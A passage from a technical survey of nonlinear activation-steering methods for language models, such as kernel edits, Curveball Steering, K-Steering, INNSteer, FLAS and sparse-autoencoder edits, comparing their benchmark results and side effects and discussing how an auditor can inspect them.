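The source point does not move, because the pulls on it cancel and the algorithm stops when the gradient is zero. But activations at 0.01 and −0.01 would end up more than 2 apart. An activation already at a target overshoots it, because the source still pushes it. The references have almost no influence on an activation at 10, yet the rescaling still moves it a full step. An auditor can find most such places by recording the gradient's length before the rescaling.

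The edit of any one activation is also easy to trace because it is a weighted sum of pulls and pushes from stored examples. An auditor can list the examples with the largest weights and read the texts they came from, which none of the trained neural editors allows. However, the auditor still cannot tell which properties of those examples mattered.

The bandwidth σ affects how far the edit departs from a fixed vector. If σ is very large, the similarities are close to 1 and the direction approaches the difference in means. The direction also approaches the difference in means, at any bandwidth, if the references are about equally far from the activation. Abdullaev and colleagues by default set σ to the median distance between references, which doesn't rule out this second case. An auditor can check by comparing the edit's direction with the difference in means on ordinary inputs. If the two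 nearly agree, the kernel adds little except extra computation.

The choice of kernel is also weak evidence about how a model represents a behaviour. Abdullaev and colleagues selected among five kernel families for each of six behaviours, including sycophancy and a preference for short-term rewards, using 50 validation questions per behaviour. The selected family was the same for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on three behaviours and different on the other three. With so few questions, some of these selections may be due to chance.

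### Steering in kernel coordinates

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, use a polynomial kernel, (x·y + γ)ᵖ with p equal to 2 or 3, to build new coordinates. Their method starts with kernel principal component analysis, which finds the few coordinates φ(h) along which the kernel features of the training activations vary most. In these coordinates, they compute the mean of each class and the vector ẑ of length 1 that points from one mean to the other. The edit is

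h' = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αẑ) + [h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))]

As in kernel erasure, a point in feature space may not correspond to any activation, so φ⁻¹ is only an approximate inverse. The term in brackets is the part of the activation that the new coordinates don't capture. Adding it back ensures that the edit changes nothing when α is zero. For larger α, this remainder may not fit the new position, because it was computed at the old one.

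The latent vector ẑ is easy to write down, but its effect on an activation depends on where that activation is. Raval and colleagues examined this effect in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on questions about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown. They took a small step along ẑ from each activation and computed the cosine similarity between the resulting displacement and the global difference vector (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles). The similarities varied widely and formed two groups. The displacements also differed in length, although the latent step was always the same.

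They conclude that different regions of activation space need different edits and that Curveball Steering adapts its edits to the region. As further evidence, they clustered the activations without the behaviour and computed a difference vector from each cluster to the matching activations with the behaviour. These local vectors differed substantially from the global difference vector.

That result can occur even when a fixed vector is enough. Suppose the activations without the behaviour are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), those with it are at (4, 1) and (4, −1), and the two groups are paired at random. The matches of (0, 1) average (4, 0), so its local vector is (4, −1), while the local vector for (0, −1) is (4, 1). Yet adding (4, 0) to every activation in the first group produces the second group exactly. In real data, both activations in a pair come from the same question, so their positions are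 probably related, but the cluster test doesn't distinguish the effect of imperfect pairing from curvature.

The lengths give a more direct test of adaptation. Raval and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the length of each displacement and the distance from the activation to its paired target:

| Behaviour or style | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.54 |
| Power-seeking | 0.43 |
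| Wealth-seeking | 0.38 |
| Corrigibility | −0.42 |
| Rudeness | 0.14 |
| Sadness | 0.09 |
| Excitement | 0.06 |
| Humour | −0.002 |

For three behaviours, activations that have further to go tend to move further. For corrigibility the relation is reversed, and for the four styles it is weak or absent. Raval and colleagues suggest using this correlation to decide when Curveball Steering is likely to work better than a fixed vector. I think that is sensible, but the figures also show that an edit can vary between activations without varying in the way the task requires.

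### Gradients of a trained classifier

K-Steering, from Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, replaces the stored examples with a small classifier. An MLP with two hidden layers of 256 units computes a score s_c(h) for each of several styles c, such as six conversational tones or ten ways of debating. The user picks styles to steer towards and styles to avoid, and the edit follows a gradient:

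L(h) = mean of s_c over avoided styles − mean of s_c over wanted styles

h' = h − α∇L(h)

The method can repeat the step several times with a smaller α each time. It resembles the gradient-based edits that scored well against independent probes on GPT-2 and Pythia, but it uses the gradient itself instead of the signs of its coordinates.

Each hidden unit in K-Steering's classifier outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, so the scores are linear within any region where the same units are active. The gradient is constant within each region, so a single step adds one of a large collection of fixed vectors, and the activation determines which. An auditor can compute the vector for any activation and count how many different vectors occur in a sample of text, but with 512 hidden units, there may be far too many to list in advance.

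Oozeer and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid assuming that behaviours combine linearly, but it does this only over several steps. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a single step towards two tones is the average of the steps towards each tone from the same activation. Over several steps the tones can interact, because moving towards one changes the gradient for the other.

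The classifier also scores each token position separately, and the algorithm averages these scores over the whole text. The gradient at one position therefore depends on the other positions only through how many there are, although Oozeer and colleagues describe the averaging as taking the whole sequence into account.

To evaluate K-Steering, Oozeer and colleagues trained a second classifier on held-out activations from the model's final layer and never used it to compute edits. It has the same design as the classifier they did use for edits, so the two may share weaknesses. But an edit at an earlier layer must persist through the remaining layers to affect the second classifier, which makes this a harder test than a probe at the edited layer.

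### Invertible latent maps

Nguyen and Le (2026), in *Beyond Linear Activation Steering*, avoid the approximate inverse of Curveball Steering. Their method, INNSteer, trains an invertible neural network φ to map activations into a space where behaviours are easier to separate linearly, and then applies

h' = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αv)

The latent edit is a fixed vector, but the resulting change to the activation can vary in direction and length. To see how, consider the map

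φ(x, y) = (xe⁻ʸ, y)

and add ln 10, about 2.3, to the second latent coordinate. After the inverse map, (x, y) has become (10x, y + 2.3). The points (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0) move to (2, 2.3) and (−2, 2.3), so their first coordinates land on the two targets of the kernel example. One latent vector has moved them in opposite directions along x, at the cost of shifting y.

Adding a constant in an invertible map's latent space can move activations in opposite directions only if there is a second dimension. A continuous invertible function of one variable either always rises or always falls, so adding the constant would move every activation in the same direction. The kernel edit can move activations in opposite directions even in one dimension, although the invertible map is the one that uses a neural network.

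An auditor who looked only at the latent vector (0, 2.3) would see no reason for x to change. That information is all in φ, so the audit has to cover φ too. A simple latent vector also doesn't show that the model represents the behaviour simply, since a flexible φ can create the simplicity, as nonlinear alignment maps do. Invertibility does guarantee that subtracting αv in latent space recovers the original activation, up to rounding.

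### A flow that follows a text description

With the methods above, a researcher collects examples for each behaviour and fits an edit to them. FLAS, the editor that Jin and colleagues built for Gemma-2-2B, instead computes the edit from a description c in words. The central part is a velocity field v(h, t, c), a trained function that determines in which direction and how fast an activation should move at time t. FLAS starts from the model's activation h₀ and takes N steps:

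h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c)

The total time T controls the strength. By default T is 2 and N is 3, so FLAS evaluates the velocity at times 0, 2/3 and 4/3, and each time moves the activation by two thirds of that velocity. If the velocity were the same at every activation and time, the three steps would add up to a fixed vector.

One transformer block computes the velocity as the difference between its output and its input. Frozen copies of Gemma's first two layers turn the description into a sequence of vectors. At each step, the block adds a signal for the current time to the activations. One attention layer then adds information from the description to each activation, a second adds information from earlier tokens, and an MLP processes the result.

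Jin and colleagues trained the block on prompts, concept descriptions and responses that express the concept. They drew T at random between 0.5 and 2, ran the three steps, and adjusted the block to make the response more likely. They also added a small penalty to discourage the velocities for different concepts from pointing the same way.

An exact flow along a smooth velocity field is invertible, but FLAS approximates the flow with three large steps, which may not be invertible. For example, if the velocity is −1.5h, an exact flow over T = 2 shrinks every activation to about 5 percent of its size, and running the flow backwards restores it. FLAS's first step would set every activation to zero, which can't be undone. An auditor therefore can't assume that the trained editor has the mathematical properties of a flow.

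FLAS is also harder to audit because it produces a different edit for every description, including descriptions of concepts that weren't in its training data. An audit of the edit for "cheerful tone" doesn't cover the edit for "upbeat mood", and nobody can test every phrase a user might enter.

*UniSteer* (2026) edits an activation by running it part of the way backwards along a flow for a source description, then forwards along the flow for a target description. Going further back makes the edit stronger. If the two descriptions are the same, an exact computation would return the original activation, so an auditor can run this case to measure the numerical error.

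### Whether the shape of the flow explains it

Jin and colleagues used a ten-step version of FLAS to record the activations along the path for each of 60 concepts. They averaged the activations over 40 generated tokens and plotted the displacements along the directions in which they varied most. The paths for all concepts started in a shared direction, bent sharply, and then continued towards separate regions.

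Jin and colleagues also compared the velocities token by token and found the same pattern. At T = 2, late steps had cosine similarities above 0.7 with each other but below 0.25 with early steps. The token-level comparison matters because averaging alone could produce a bend if tokens moved in straight lines but at different times.

In the three-step version, they compared the total displacements at different tokens, using 100 pairs of a new concept and a prompt. The mean cosine similarity was 0.294, with a standard deviation of 0.133, whereas a fixed vector would give 1. Displacements were more similar at nearby tokens than at distant ones, and those at prompt tokens were more similar to each other than to those at generated tokens.

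Jin and colleagues conclude from these analyses that effective steering requires curved, multi-step paths that differ between tokens. The measurements show that FLAS works this way, but not that every effective edit must, or that the curves follow the shape of Gemma's own representations.

One reason for doubt is that Gemma's later layers receive only the end point, so a straight jump to it would produce exactly the same text. Intermediate points roughly correspond to edits with a smaller T, so most of the path is not arbitrary. But training never used a T below 0.5, so the training loss never tested any point in the first quarter of a T = 2 path as a finished edit. The shared opening direction may fall partly in that quarter.

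The training penalty could also explain the bend. It compares the velocities for different concepts only at the final step, so it pushes late steps apart but not early ones, which matches the plots. Jin and colleagues trained a version without the penalty to measure its effect on the text. If the paths in that version also begin together and then separate, the penalty is not the cause.

The cosine similarity of 0.294 is also compatible with a fairly large shared component. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Suppose all token displacements are equally long and each is the sum of a common vector and a token-specific part, with these parts orthogonal to each other and to the common vector. The common vector would then account for about 29 percent of each displacement's squared length.

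So far, this kind of inspection describes the edit without explaining it. An explanation should let an auditor predict what FLAS will do with a new prompt or description, or identify which parts of the displacement change the text. Path plots and average similarities do neither, and many different editors could produce the same ones. An auditor could get closer to an explanation by changing the edit itself, for instance by replacing every token's displacement with the average over tokens and generating the text again. If the style survived, a fixed vector would be enough to produce it for that prompt. If the style disappeared, the auditor could restore the variation for one group of tokens at a time to find out where it matters.

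## Measured gains and side effects of more expressive steering

An edit that adapts to each activation should steer more strongly than a fixed vector, or do less damage at the same strength. To test this fairly, researchers have to score all the edits the same way and train them on the same data. Most comparisons use the same scoring but not the same training data.

### The AxBench score

For *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues took 500 short descriptions of concepts and steered Gemma-2 models towards each one while the models answered ten everyday instructions. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how clearly it expressed the concept (C), how closely it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

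score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. An edit therefore fails if it is too weak to bring up the concept or so strong that the text becomes incoherent.

The score does not measure whether an answer is true. In an example from Jin and colleagues, FLAS steers an explanation of why city dwellers can't see the stars towards "numerical references or identifiers". The steered answer attributes a count of 181,000 artificial lights to a US government agency and mentions $1,200 of environmental damage "through miscalculations". It scored 1.2, while a prompted model's answer, which explained light pollution without numbers, scored 0.

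These are the scores on Gemma-2-2B, with edits at layer 20 and concepts that the trained methods had seen in training ("held-in" concepts):

| Method | What it does at test time | What its designers fitted it to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Adds a fixed vector | Concept labels | 0.091 |
| AcT | Rescales and shifts each coordinate | Activations with and without the concept | 0.144 |
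| Difference in means | Adds a fixed vector | Activations with and without the concept | 0.178 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds a fixed vector | Desired responses and concept detection | 0.509 |
| LoReFT | Applies a low-rank affine map | Desired responses | 0.722 |
| Prompting | Adds instructions to the text | – | 0.731 |
| FLAS | Applies a transformer block three times | Desired responses for some 16,000 concepts | 1.025 |

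The scores seem to rise with expressiveness, but the fitting methods differ too. Three of the edits add a single vector, and their scores range from 0.091 to 0.509. A fourth vector, which Wu and colleagues trained only to make the desired responses more likely, scored 0.001. AcT is more expressive than a fixed vector but scored lower than the difference in means. LoReFT's lead over ReFT-r1 also depends on the layer. It shrinks from 0.213 to 0.068 at layer 10 because ReFT-r1 does much better there.

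FLAS differs from the other edits in almost every way. It learned from thousands of concepts, while each of the others was fitted to a single concept with at most 144 examples. Jin and colleagues took most of the other scores from earlier papers and let FLAS write up to 256 tokens instead of 128. But the choice of strength favours the older edits. AxBench chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half, while Jin and colleagues used one strength for every concept.

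FLAS needs a lot of training data to outperform prompting. On held-out concepts, which were absent from its training data, FLAS scored 1.015 and prompting scored 0.762. When Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on fewer concepts, it did not overtake prompting until the number of training concepts reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. Its lead is much smaller on Gemma-2-9B, where it scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. The 95 percent confidence interval for FLAS's score on the smaller model is 0.968 to 1.060, and an interval of similar width would easily cover the gap on Gemma-2-9B.

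### What repeated steps add

A cleaner test of expressiveness is to change FLAS itself and keep the training data the same. These are scores on held-out concepts for Gemma-2-2B:

| Version of FLAS | Score |
|---|---|
| One step | 0.837 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| Three steps (standard) | 1.015 |
| Ten steps | 1.020 |
| Three steps, three blocks instead of one | 0.996 |
| Three steps, no attention between tokens | 0.969 |
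| Three steps, no MLP | 0.955 |
| Three steps, no penalty on similar velocities | 0.932 |

Going from one step to three raises the score by 0.178, far more than the sampling error. This is good evidence that a more expressive edit can steer better, but only up to a point, since adding more steps or blocks didn't help further. Attention between tokens contributes only 0.046. Dropping the penalty, which changes the training but not the function class, lowers the score more than removing either attention between tokens or the MLP.

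However, the one-step version is already a nonlinear edit that varies from token to token, so the table doesn't show how much FLAS gains over a fixed vector. Measuring that would require training a version on the same 16,000 concepts that adds one vector per description to every token. The nearest existing method is HyperSteer, a 2.6-billion-parameter network that takes a description and the model's activations and produces a single vector. It scored 0.608 on held-out concepts, but its architecture and training differ from those of FLAS in other ways.

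### Side effects on equal training data

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairer comparison. Its test suite, SteerScope, applies 15 metrics to 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Four of the methods are baselines that use prompts or change the model's weights. All the methods used the same 500 concepts except full fine-tuning, which used 20.

Eleven of the metrics measure side effects. They cover relevance, fluency, factual knowledge, truthfulness, language understanding, elementary mathematics, exact instruction following, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. With every metric oriented so that higher is better, the composite side effect at strength α is

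(1/11) Σⱼ [mⱼ(0) − mⱼ(α)] / rangeⱼ

where mⱼ(0) is the unsteered model's result on metric j. A value of 0.10 means that the metrics fell by an average of ten percent of their range. Because it is an average, an improvement on one metric can hide damage on another. Some weak edits did improve individual metrics. On Gemma-2-2B, the gains in factual knowledge vanished or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, so they came from the particular concept and not from a small disturbance as such.

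Every activation edit that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. The best performer, A-PSR, adds a learned direction at every layer and uses a gate to set the size of each step from the activation. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Yang and colleagues also drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven metrics. In more than 99.8 percent of them, no method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. When they favoured weights concentrated on a few metrics, the figure was 89 percent for the smaller model and 92 percent for the larger. A user who accepts larger side effects may still prefer an edit, because some edits have a stronger effect than prompting.

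Trained edits generally had better trade-offs than untrained ones, but more expressive edits did not consistently do better. Two untrained methods, one that rotates activations and one that steers in a larger feature space, gained less on the AxBench score than the plain difference in means. ODESteer, which follows the gradient of a nonlinear classifier for ten steps, gained only about 0.03 points on the smaller model and 0.04 on the larger. Its classifier learned to tell activations apart, not to produce text. Training on the desired text doesn't guarantee success either, since the vector that scored 0.001 in AxBench gained 0.36 points here on the smaller model but only 0.06 on the larger.

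The next table compares changes from the unsteered Gemma-2-9B on English instructions. Each component runs from 0 to 2, and the strength is the one that gave each method its best AxBench score:

| Method | Form of the edit | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Difference in means | Fixed vector | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
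| ReFT-r1 | Fixed vector | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| S-PSR | Gated vector, one layer | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| A-PSR | Gated vector, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoReFT | Low-rank affine map, four layers | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| HyperSteer | Vector computed from description and prompt | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| FLAS | Transformer block, three steps | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

ReFT-r1, S-PSR, LoReFT and HyperSteer all have nearly the same effect, but ReFT-r1 loses at least twice as much relevance as the others, as one would expect if a fixed vector pushes too hard in some places to push hard enough in others. On the smaller model, however, S-PSR lost more relevance than ReFT-r1 (0.59 against 0.32) for a slightly larger effect. LoReFT may also owe part of its advantage to editing three extra layers. A-PSR has the same form as S-PSR but edits every layer, and it did better on all three figures.

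FLAS has no advantage over LoReFT in this table, although it is much more expressive. On the smaller model, LoReFT raised the AxBench score by 0.877 and FLAS by 0.615, which reverses their order in the earlier results. The most likely reason is that FLAS had 500 training concepts instead of 16,000. FLAS also needs many examples per concept. With 24 per concept, it gained 0.171 on Gemma-2-9B, less than difference-in-means steering (0.209) and LoReFT (0.587).

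Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. Yang and colleagues note that human raters of AxBench answers agreed with one another only moderately (a correlation of 0.57), and that the judge agreed with them about as well (0.58).

### Transfer to other languages

An edit that adapts to activations might learn rules that work only on text like its training data. Yang and colleagues tested this by keeping each edit and its strength fixed and translating the instructions into Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They define retention as the average gain in AxBench score over those four languages, divided by the gain in English:

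| Method | Retention, Gemma-2-2B | Retention, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| A-PSR | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LoReFT | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| HyperSteer | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Retention does not consistently rise or fall with expressiveness on either model. On the smaller model, the most expressive edit and one of the simplest have almost the same low retention, and two edits of intermediate complexity retain the most. On the larger model, the difference in means, which is a fixed vector, rises to third place, and ReFT-r1, also a fixed vector, comes last.

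FLAS and the difference in means also failed in different ways on the smaller model, despite their similar figures. The difference in means expressed concepts equally well in the other languages (a gain of 0.31 in both cases), but its loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58. FLAS expressed the concept much less, with its gain falling from 1.06 to 0.47. A rule that depends on the activation can fail in this way if the new activations differ too much from those it was trained on. But A-PSR's gate also depends on the activation, and A-PSR transferred best of all the edits. FLAS lost little of its concept expression on the larger model (1.15 to 1.01). The steering strength may have contributed to its failure on the smaller model, where SteerScope ran FLAS with a flow time of 2.5, above the range of 0.5 to 2 used in training.

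### Kernel edits against fixed vectors

Abdullaev and colleagues compared their kernel edits with the difference in means on six behaviours, using multiple-choice questions and a system prompt that discouraged the behaviour. The score is the probability that the model gives to the answer matching the behaviour. They tuned each edit on 50 questions per behaviour and tested it on 50 others. They also ran each edited model on short versions of five general benchmarks. The table shows averages in percent:

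| Edit | Gemma-2-9B: behaviour | Gemma-2-9B: benchmarks | Mistral-7B: behaviour | Mistral-7B: benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.80 | 71.67 | 31.69 | 69.70 |
| Difference in means | 80.51 | 58.99 | 66.31 | 58.77 |
| Gaussian kernel | 82.46 | 58.66 | 70.54 | 62.57 |
| Kernel chosen for each behaviour | 83.90 | 56.54 | 81.26 | 62.28 |

On Mistral, choosing a kernel for each behaviour gives a much stronger effect with less damage. On Gemma, the gain is 3.4 points, most of it from one behaviour, corrigibility, and benchmark scores fall more. The kernel edits also had more settings to search, so some of the gain may come from the extra tuning. Choosing a kernel using the 50 questions didn't always find the best one. For survival instinct on Gemma, the chosen kernel scored 75.5 on the test questions, while the other four scored about 82.

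All of the edits, including the fixed vector, lowered the models' benchmark scores by 7 to 15 points. The behaviour score reflects only the probability of one answer letter, so it can't show whether longer text would stay coherent.

Raval and colleagues compared Curveball Steering, which moves activations in the coordinates of a polynomial kernel, with the difference in means on two small models. The first four rows show the rise, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the matching answer. The others show the rise in a judge's score, out of 100, for freely written text:

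| Behaviour or style | Llama-3.2-1B: Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B: vector | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
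| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball wins ten of the sixteen comparisons, loses five and ties one. Its wins on multiple-choice questions with Phi are hard to interpret because the fixed vectors had almost no effect there. Fixed vectors for the four styles worked well on Phi, so the strengths tested for the multiple-choice behaviours may have been poorly suited to fixed vectors.

Raval and colleagues proposed a diagnostic, the correlation between how far Curveball moves an activation and how far away its target is. The results on Llama agree with it fairly well. The three behaviours with a clear positive correlation are the ones on which Curveball won by a wide margin. Curveball lost on corrigibility, where the correlation is negative, and on three of the four styles, where the correlation is close to zero. But they proposed the diagnostic after seeing these results, so it still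 needs a test on new behaviours.

Curveball also needs a lot of data. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per attribute. Abdullaev and colleagues fitted it on 256 stored activations for another task and found that it had almost no effect at strengths that kept the text fluent. They suggest the smaller dataset may have put it at a disadvantage.

### Forecasting the side effects of a vector

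All of these studies measured side effects by running the edited model. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could predict side effects beforehand. They used difference-in-means vectors, 67 behaviours and three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B).

To collect side effects to predict, they first steered each model at five strengths with every vector that reliably changed its target behaviour (about 50 per model). Another language model then scored the text for all 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairings of a vector with a non-target behaviour showed a significant side effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Many side effects belong to one pattern, in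 which the model becomes more elaborate or more terse.

Cosine similarity between two steering vectors, which auditors often use to guess whether the vectors will interfere, explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. One problem is that similarity is symmetric, whereas side effects depend on which vector is used for steering. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs.

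Ong and colleagues instead predict the effect of vector vᵢ on behaviour j as

rⱼ · Wvᵢ

where W is a matrix that predicts activations a few layers later from those at the edited layer, and rⱼ is a linear probe for behaviour j at the later layer. They fit both to ordinary, unsteered text. Suppose the vector is (1, 0) and the probe is (1, 1). Comparing them directly suggests that the behaviour will increase. But if W turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −1), the prediction is −0.5, a decrease.

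For the 10 percent of side effects predicted to be largest, this method predicted the direction correctly in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. The predicted and measured rankings correlated at 0.27 to 0.39, which is higher than with raw cosine similarity (0.14 to 0.28) but far below the agreement between repeated measurements (0.79 to 0.91). Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes, because replacing W's prediction with the measured change in activations helped only a little.

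This can help an auditor decide which behaviours to test first, but it can't replace the tests. The method doesn't predict the size of an effect in points, and Ong and colleagues' main results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that their probes could detect reliably. The scores also depend on the language model used as the judge. A second language model's scores closely matched the judge's, but human raters reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of fifteen behaviours.

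Ong and colleagues leave nonlinear steering to future work. An obvious extension would be to run a nonlinear edit g on activations from ordinary text and use its average displacement in place of the vector:

rⱼ · W · mean[g(h) − h]

A forecast based on the average displacement would miss much of what makes the edit nonlinear. In the earlier kernel example, the edit moves activations at 0.2 and −0.2 by the same distance in opposite directions. If both are equally common, the average displacement is zero, so the forecast is the same as for no edit.

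## Edits through sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers make edits that depend on the activation but change it in a way that is easier to predict. An SAE is a small neural network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers edit the activation by changing how much of one direction the sum contains. The SAE computes these amounts nonlinearly, but the edit moves the activation along a line that the auditor knows in advance.

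### The arithmetic of the edit

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here σ sets negative values to zero or applies a similar cutoff. Each entry aᵢ is the value of one feature, and the matching column dᵢ of W_dec is that feature's decoder direction. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while keeping most features at zero for any one token. SAEs usually have far more features than the activation has dimensions. In Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, the smaller SAEs have about 16,000 features.

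The reconstruction ĥ misses part of the activation, and this part is the error term e = h − ĥ. The activation is therefore

h = b_dec + Σ aᵢdᵢ + e

If a researcher changes one feature from aᵢ to aᵢ' and keeps everything else, including the error, the result is

h' = h + (aᵢ' − aᵢ)dᵢ

For example, take an SAE with two features, decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder

a₁ = max(0, x₁ − 0.75x₂ − 0.25)

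a₂ = max(0, 1.25x₂ − 0.25)

The activation (3, 1) has feature values 2 and 1. Its reconstruction is 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8), so the error is (0.4, 0.2). Setting the second feature to zero gives:

| Operation | Result | Change from (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct without editing | (2.6, 0.8) | (−0.4, −0.2) |
| Remove feature 2, keep the error | (2.4, 0.2) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Remove feature 2, drop the error | (2, 0) | (−1, −1) |

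If the edit keeps the error, the activation changes by exactly −d₂. If it drops the error, the activation also loses e, which differs from token to token, so the auditor no longer knows the direction of the change in advance. Wu and colleagues add the error back when they set a feature to a chosen value. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) instead defines an edit that passes only the decoded features to the next layer.

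The SAE's reconstruction error is too large to ignore. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a fit for Gemma-2-9B which, when extrapolated, implies that even an infinitely wide SAE would leave about 19 percent of the variance unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the error into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a remainder. Dropping either part made the model's next-word predictions worse, roughly in proportion to the size of the part dropped.

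Keeping the error also has a drawback, because the error may contain some of the concept. The activation in the example equals 2.25d₁ + 1.25d₂, but the encoder's negative offset lowers its estimate of the d₂ coefficient to 1. The edit removes only that amount, so 0.25d₂ remains in the activation.

A researcher can change a feature's value by adding a constant or by clamping. Adding a constant to the feature is the same as adding a fixed vector. Clamping sets the feature to a constant c, which changes its value by c − aᵢ. If c is 5, clamping raises a value of 0 by 5 and lowers a value of 8 by 3, so a clamp meant to strengthen a concept can weaken it where it was strongest. Wu and colleagues found that clamping steered worse than addition on average, though it did markedly better in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model than in the 2-billion-parameter one.

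If the edit keeps the SAE's error, an auditor can calculate the effect on any linear reader at that layer as for a fixed vector, with aᵢ' − aᵢ as the strength. This holds for every activation, even in an SAE with random directions, because it follows from arithmetic. It doesn't show that the feature's label is right or that the feature captures the whole concept, and other parts of the model can still read the same direction. In the example, the output of a reader of the first coordinate falls from 3 to 2.4 although the edit didn't change feature 1. With 16,000 directions in 2,304 dimensions, such overlaps are unavoidable.

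### Splitting and absorption

An SAE may divide a concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect a word's first letter. In one Gemma Scope SAE, they found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". An edit that removed only the first feature would leave the first letter encoded in words that start with a capital "L".

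Absorption is harder to notice, because the feature seems to cover the whole concept but is silent on some examples of it. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation records that a word starts with S, and the second that the word is "short". An ideal SAE has one feature for each coordinate. An absorbing SAE instead uses

a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), with d₁ = (1, 0)

a₂ = max(0, x₂), with d₂ = (1, 1)

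Both reconstruct these three words perfectly:

| Word | Activation | Ideal features | Absorbing features | Ideal SAE, a₁ removed | Absorbing SAE, a₁ removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| "dog" | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The absorbing SAE needs only one active feature for "short", so training for sparsity favours it. Removing its "starts with S" feature has no effect on "short", while removing its "short" feature would also delete the information about the word's first letter.

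Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma-2-2B. A feature that detected words starting with S quite well (an F1 score of 0.81) did not activate on "short", but a feature for the word itself did. The word feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as active. When they set the word feature to zero, the model's score for the correct letter fell sharply relative to its scores for the other letters. Setting the feature to zero had little effect when they first removed the probe's direction from it.

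Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and wider and sparser SAEs showed more of it. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the average rate reached about 0.35 of the words that the probe classified correctly. Chanin and colleagues consider their measure an underestimate because it counts only cases where the main features don't activate at all and one other feature dominates. But they set its thresholds by hand, and the evidence from language models covers only the first letters of words.

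### Removing a feature and erasing a concept

Even with the ideal SAE in the table, the edit does not achieve linear guardedness for "starts with S". It leaves "short" at (0, 1) and both "sun" and "dog" at (0, 0), so a linear reader can still infer that "short" starts with S. If "sun" and "short" are equally common, the class means after the edit differ by (0, ½) with the ideal SAE and by (½, ½) with the absorbing one.

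LEACE would prevent any linear reader from recovering the concept on the fitting data, but it would have to remove the original difference in means, (1, ½), which includes part of the direction for "short". Feature removal aims to delete only one component, while erasure aims to also delete any related information that would let a linear reader infer the concept.

LEACE requires a label for every example, while a sparse autoencoder trains on unlabelled activations and can reveal concepts that nobody thought to label. However, an auditor needs labels to check whether removing a feature erased a concept, and could use those same labels to fit LEACE.

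### SAEs on random networks

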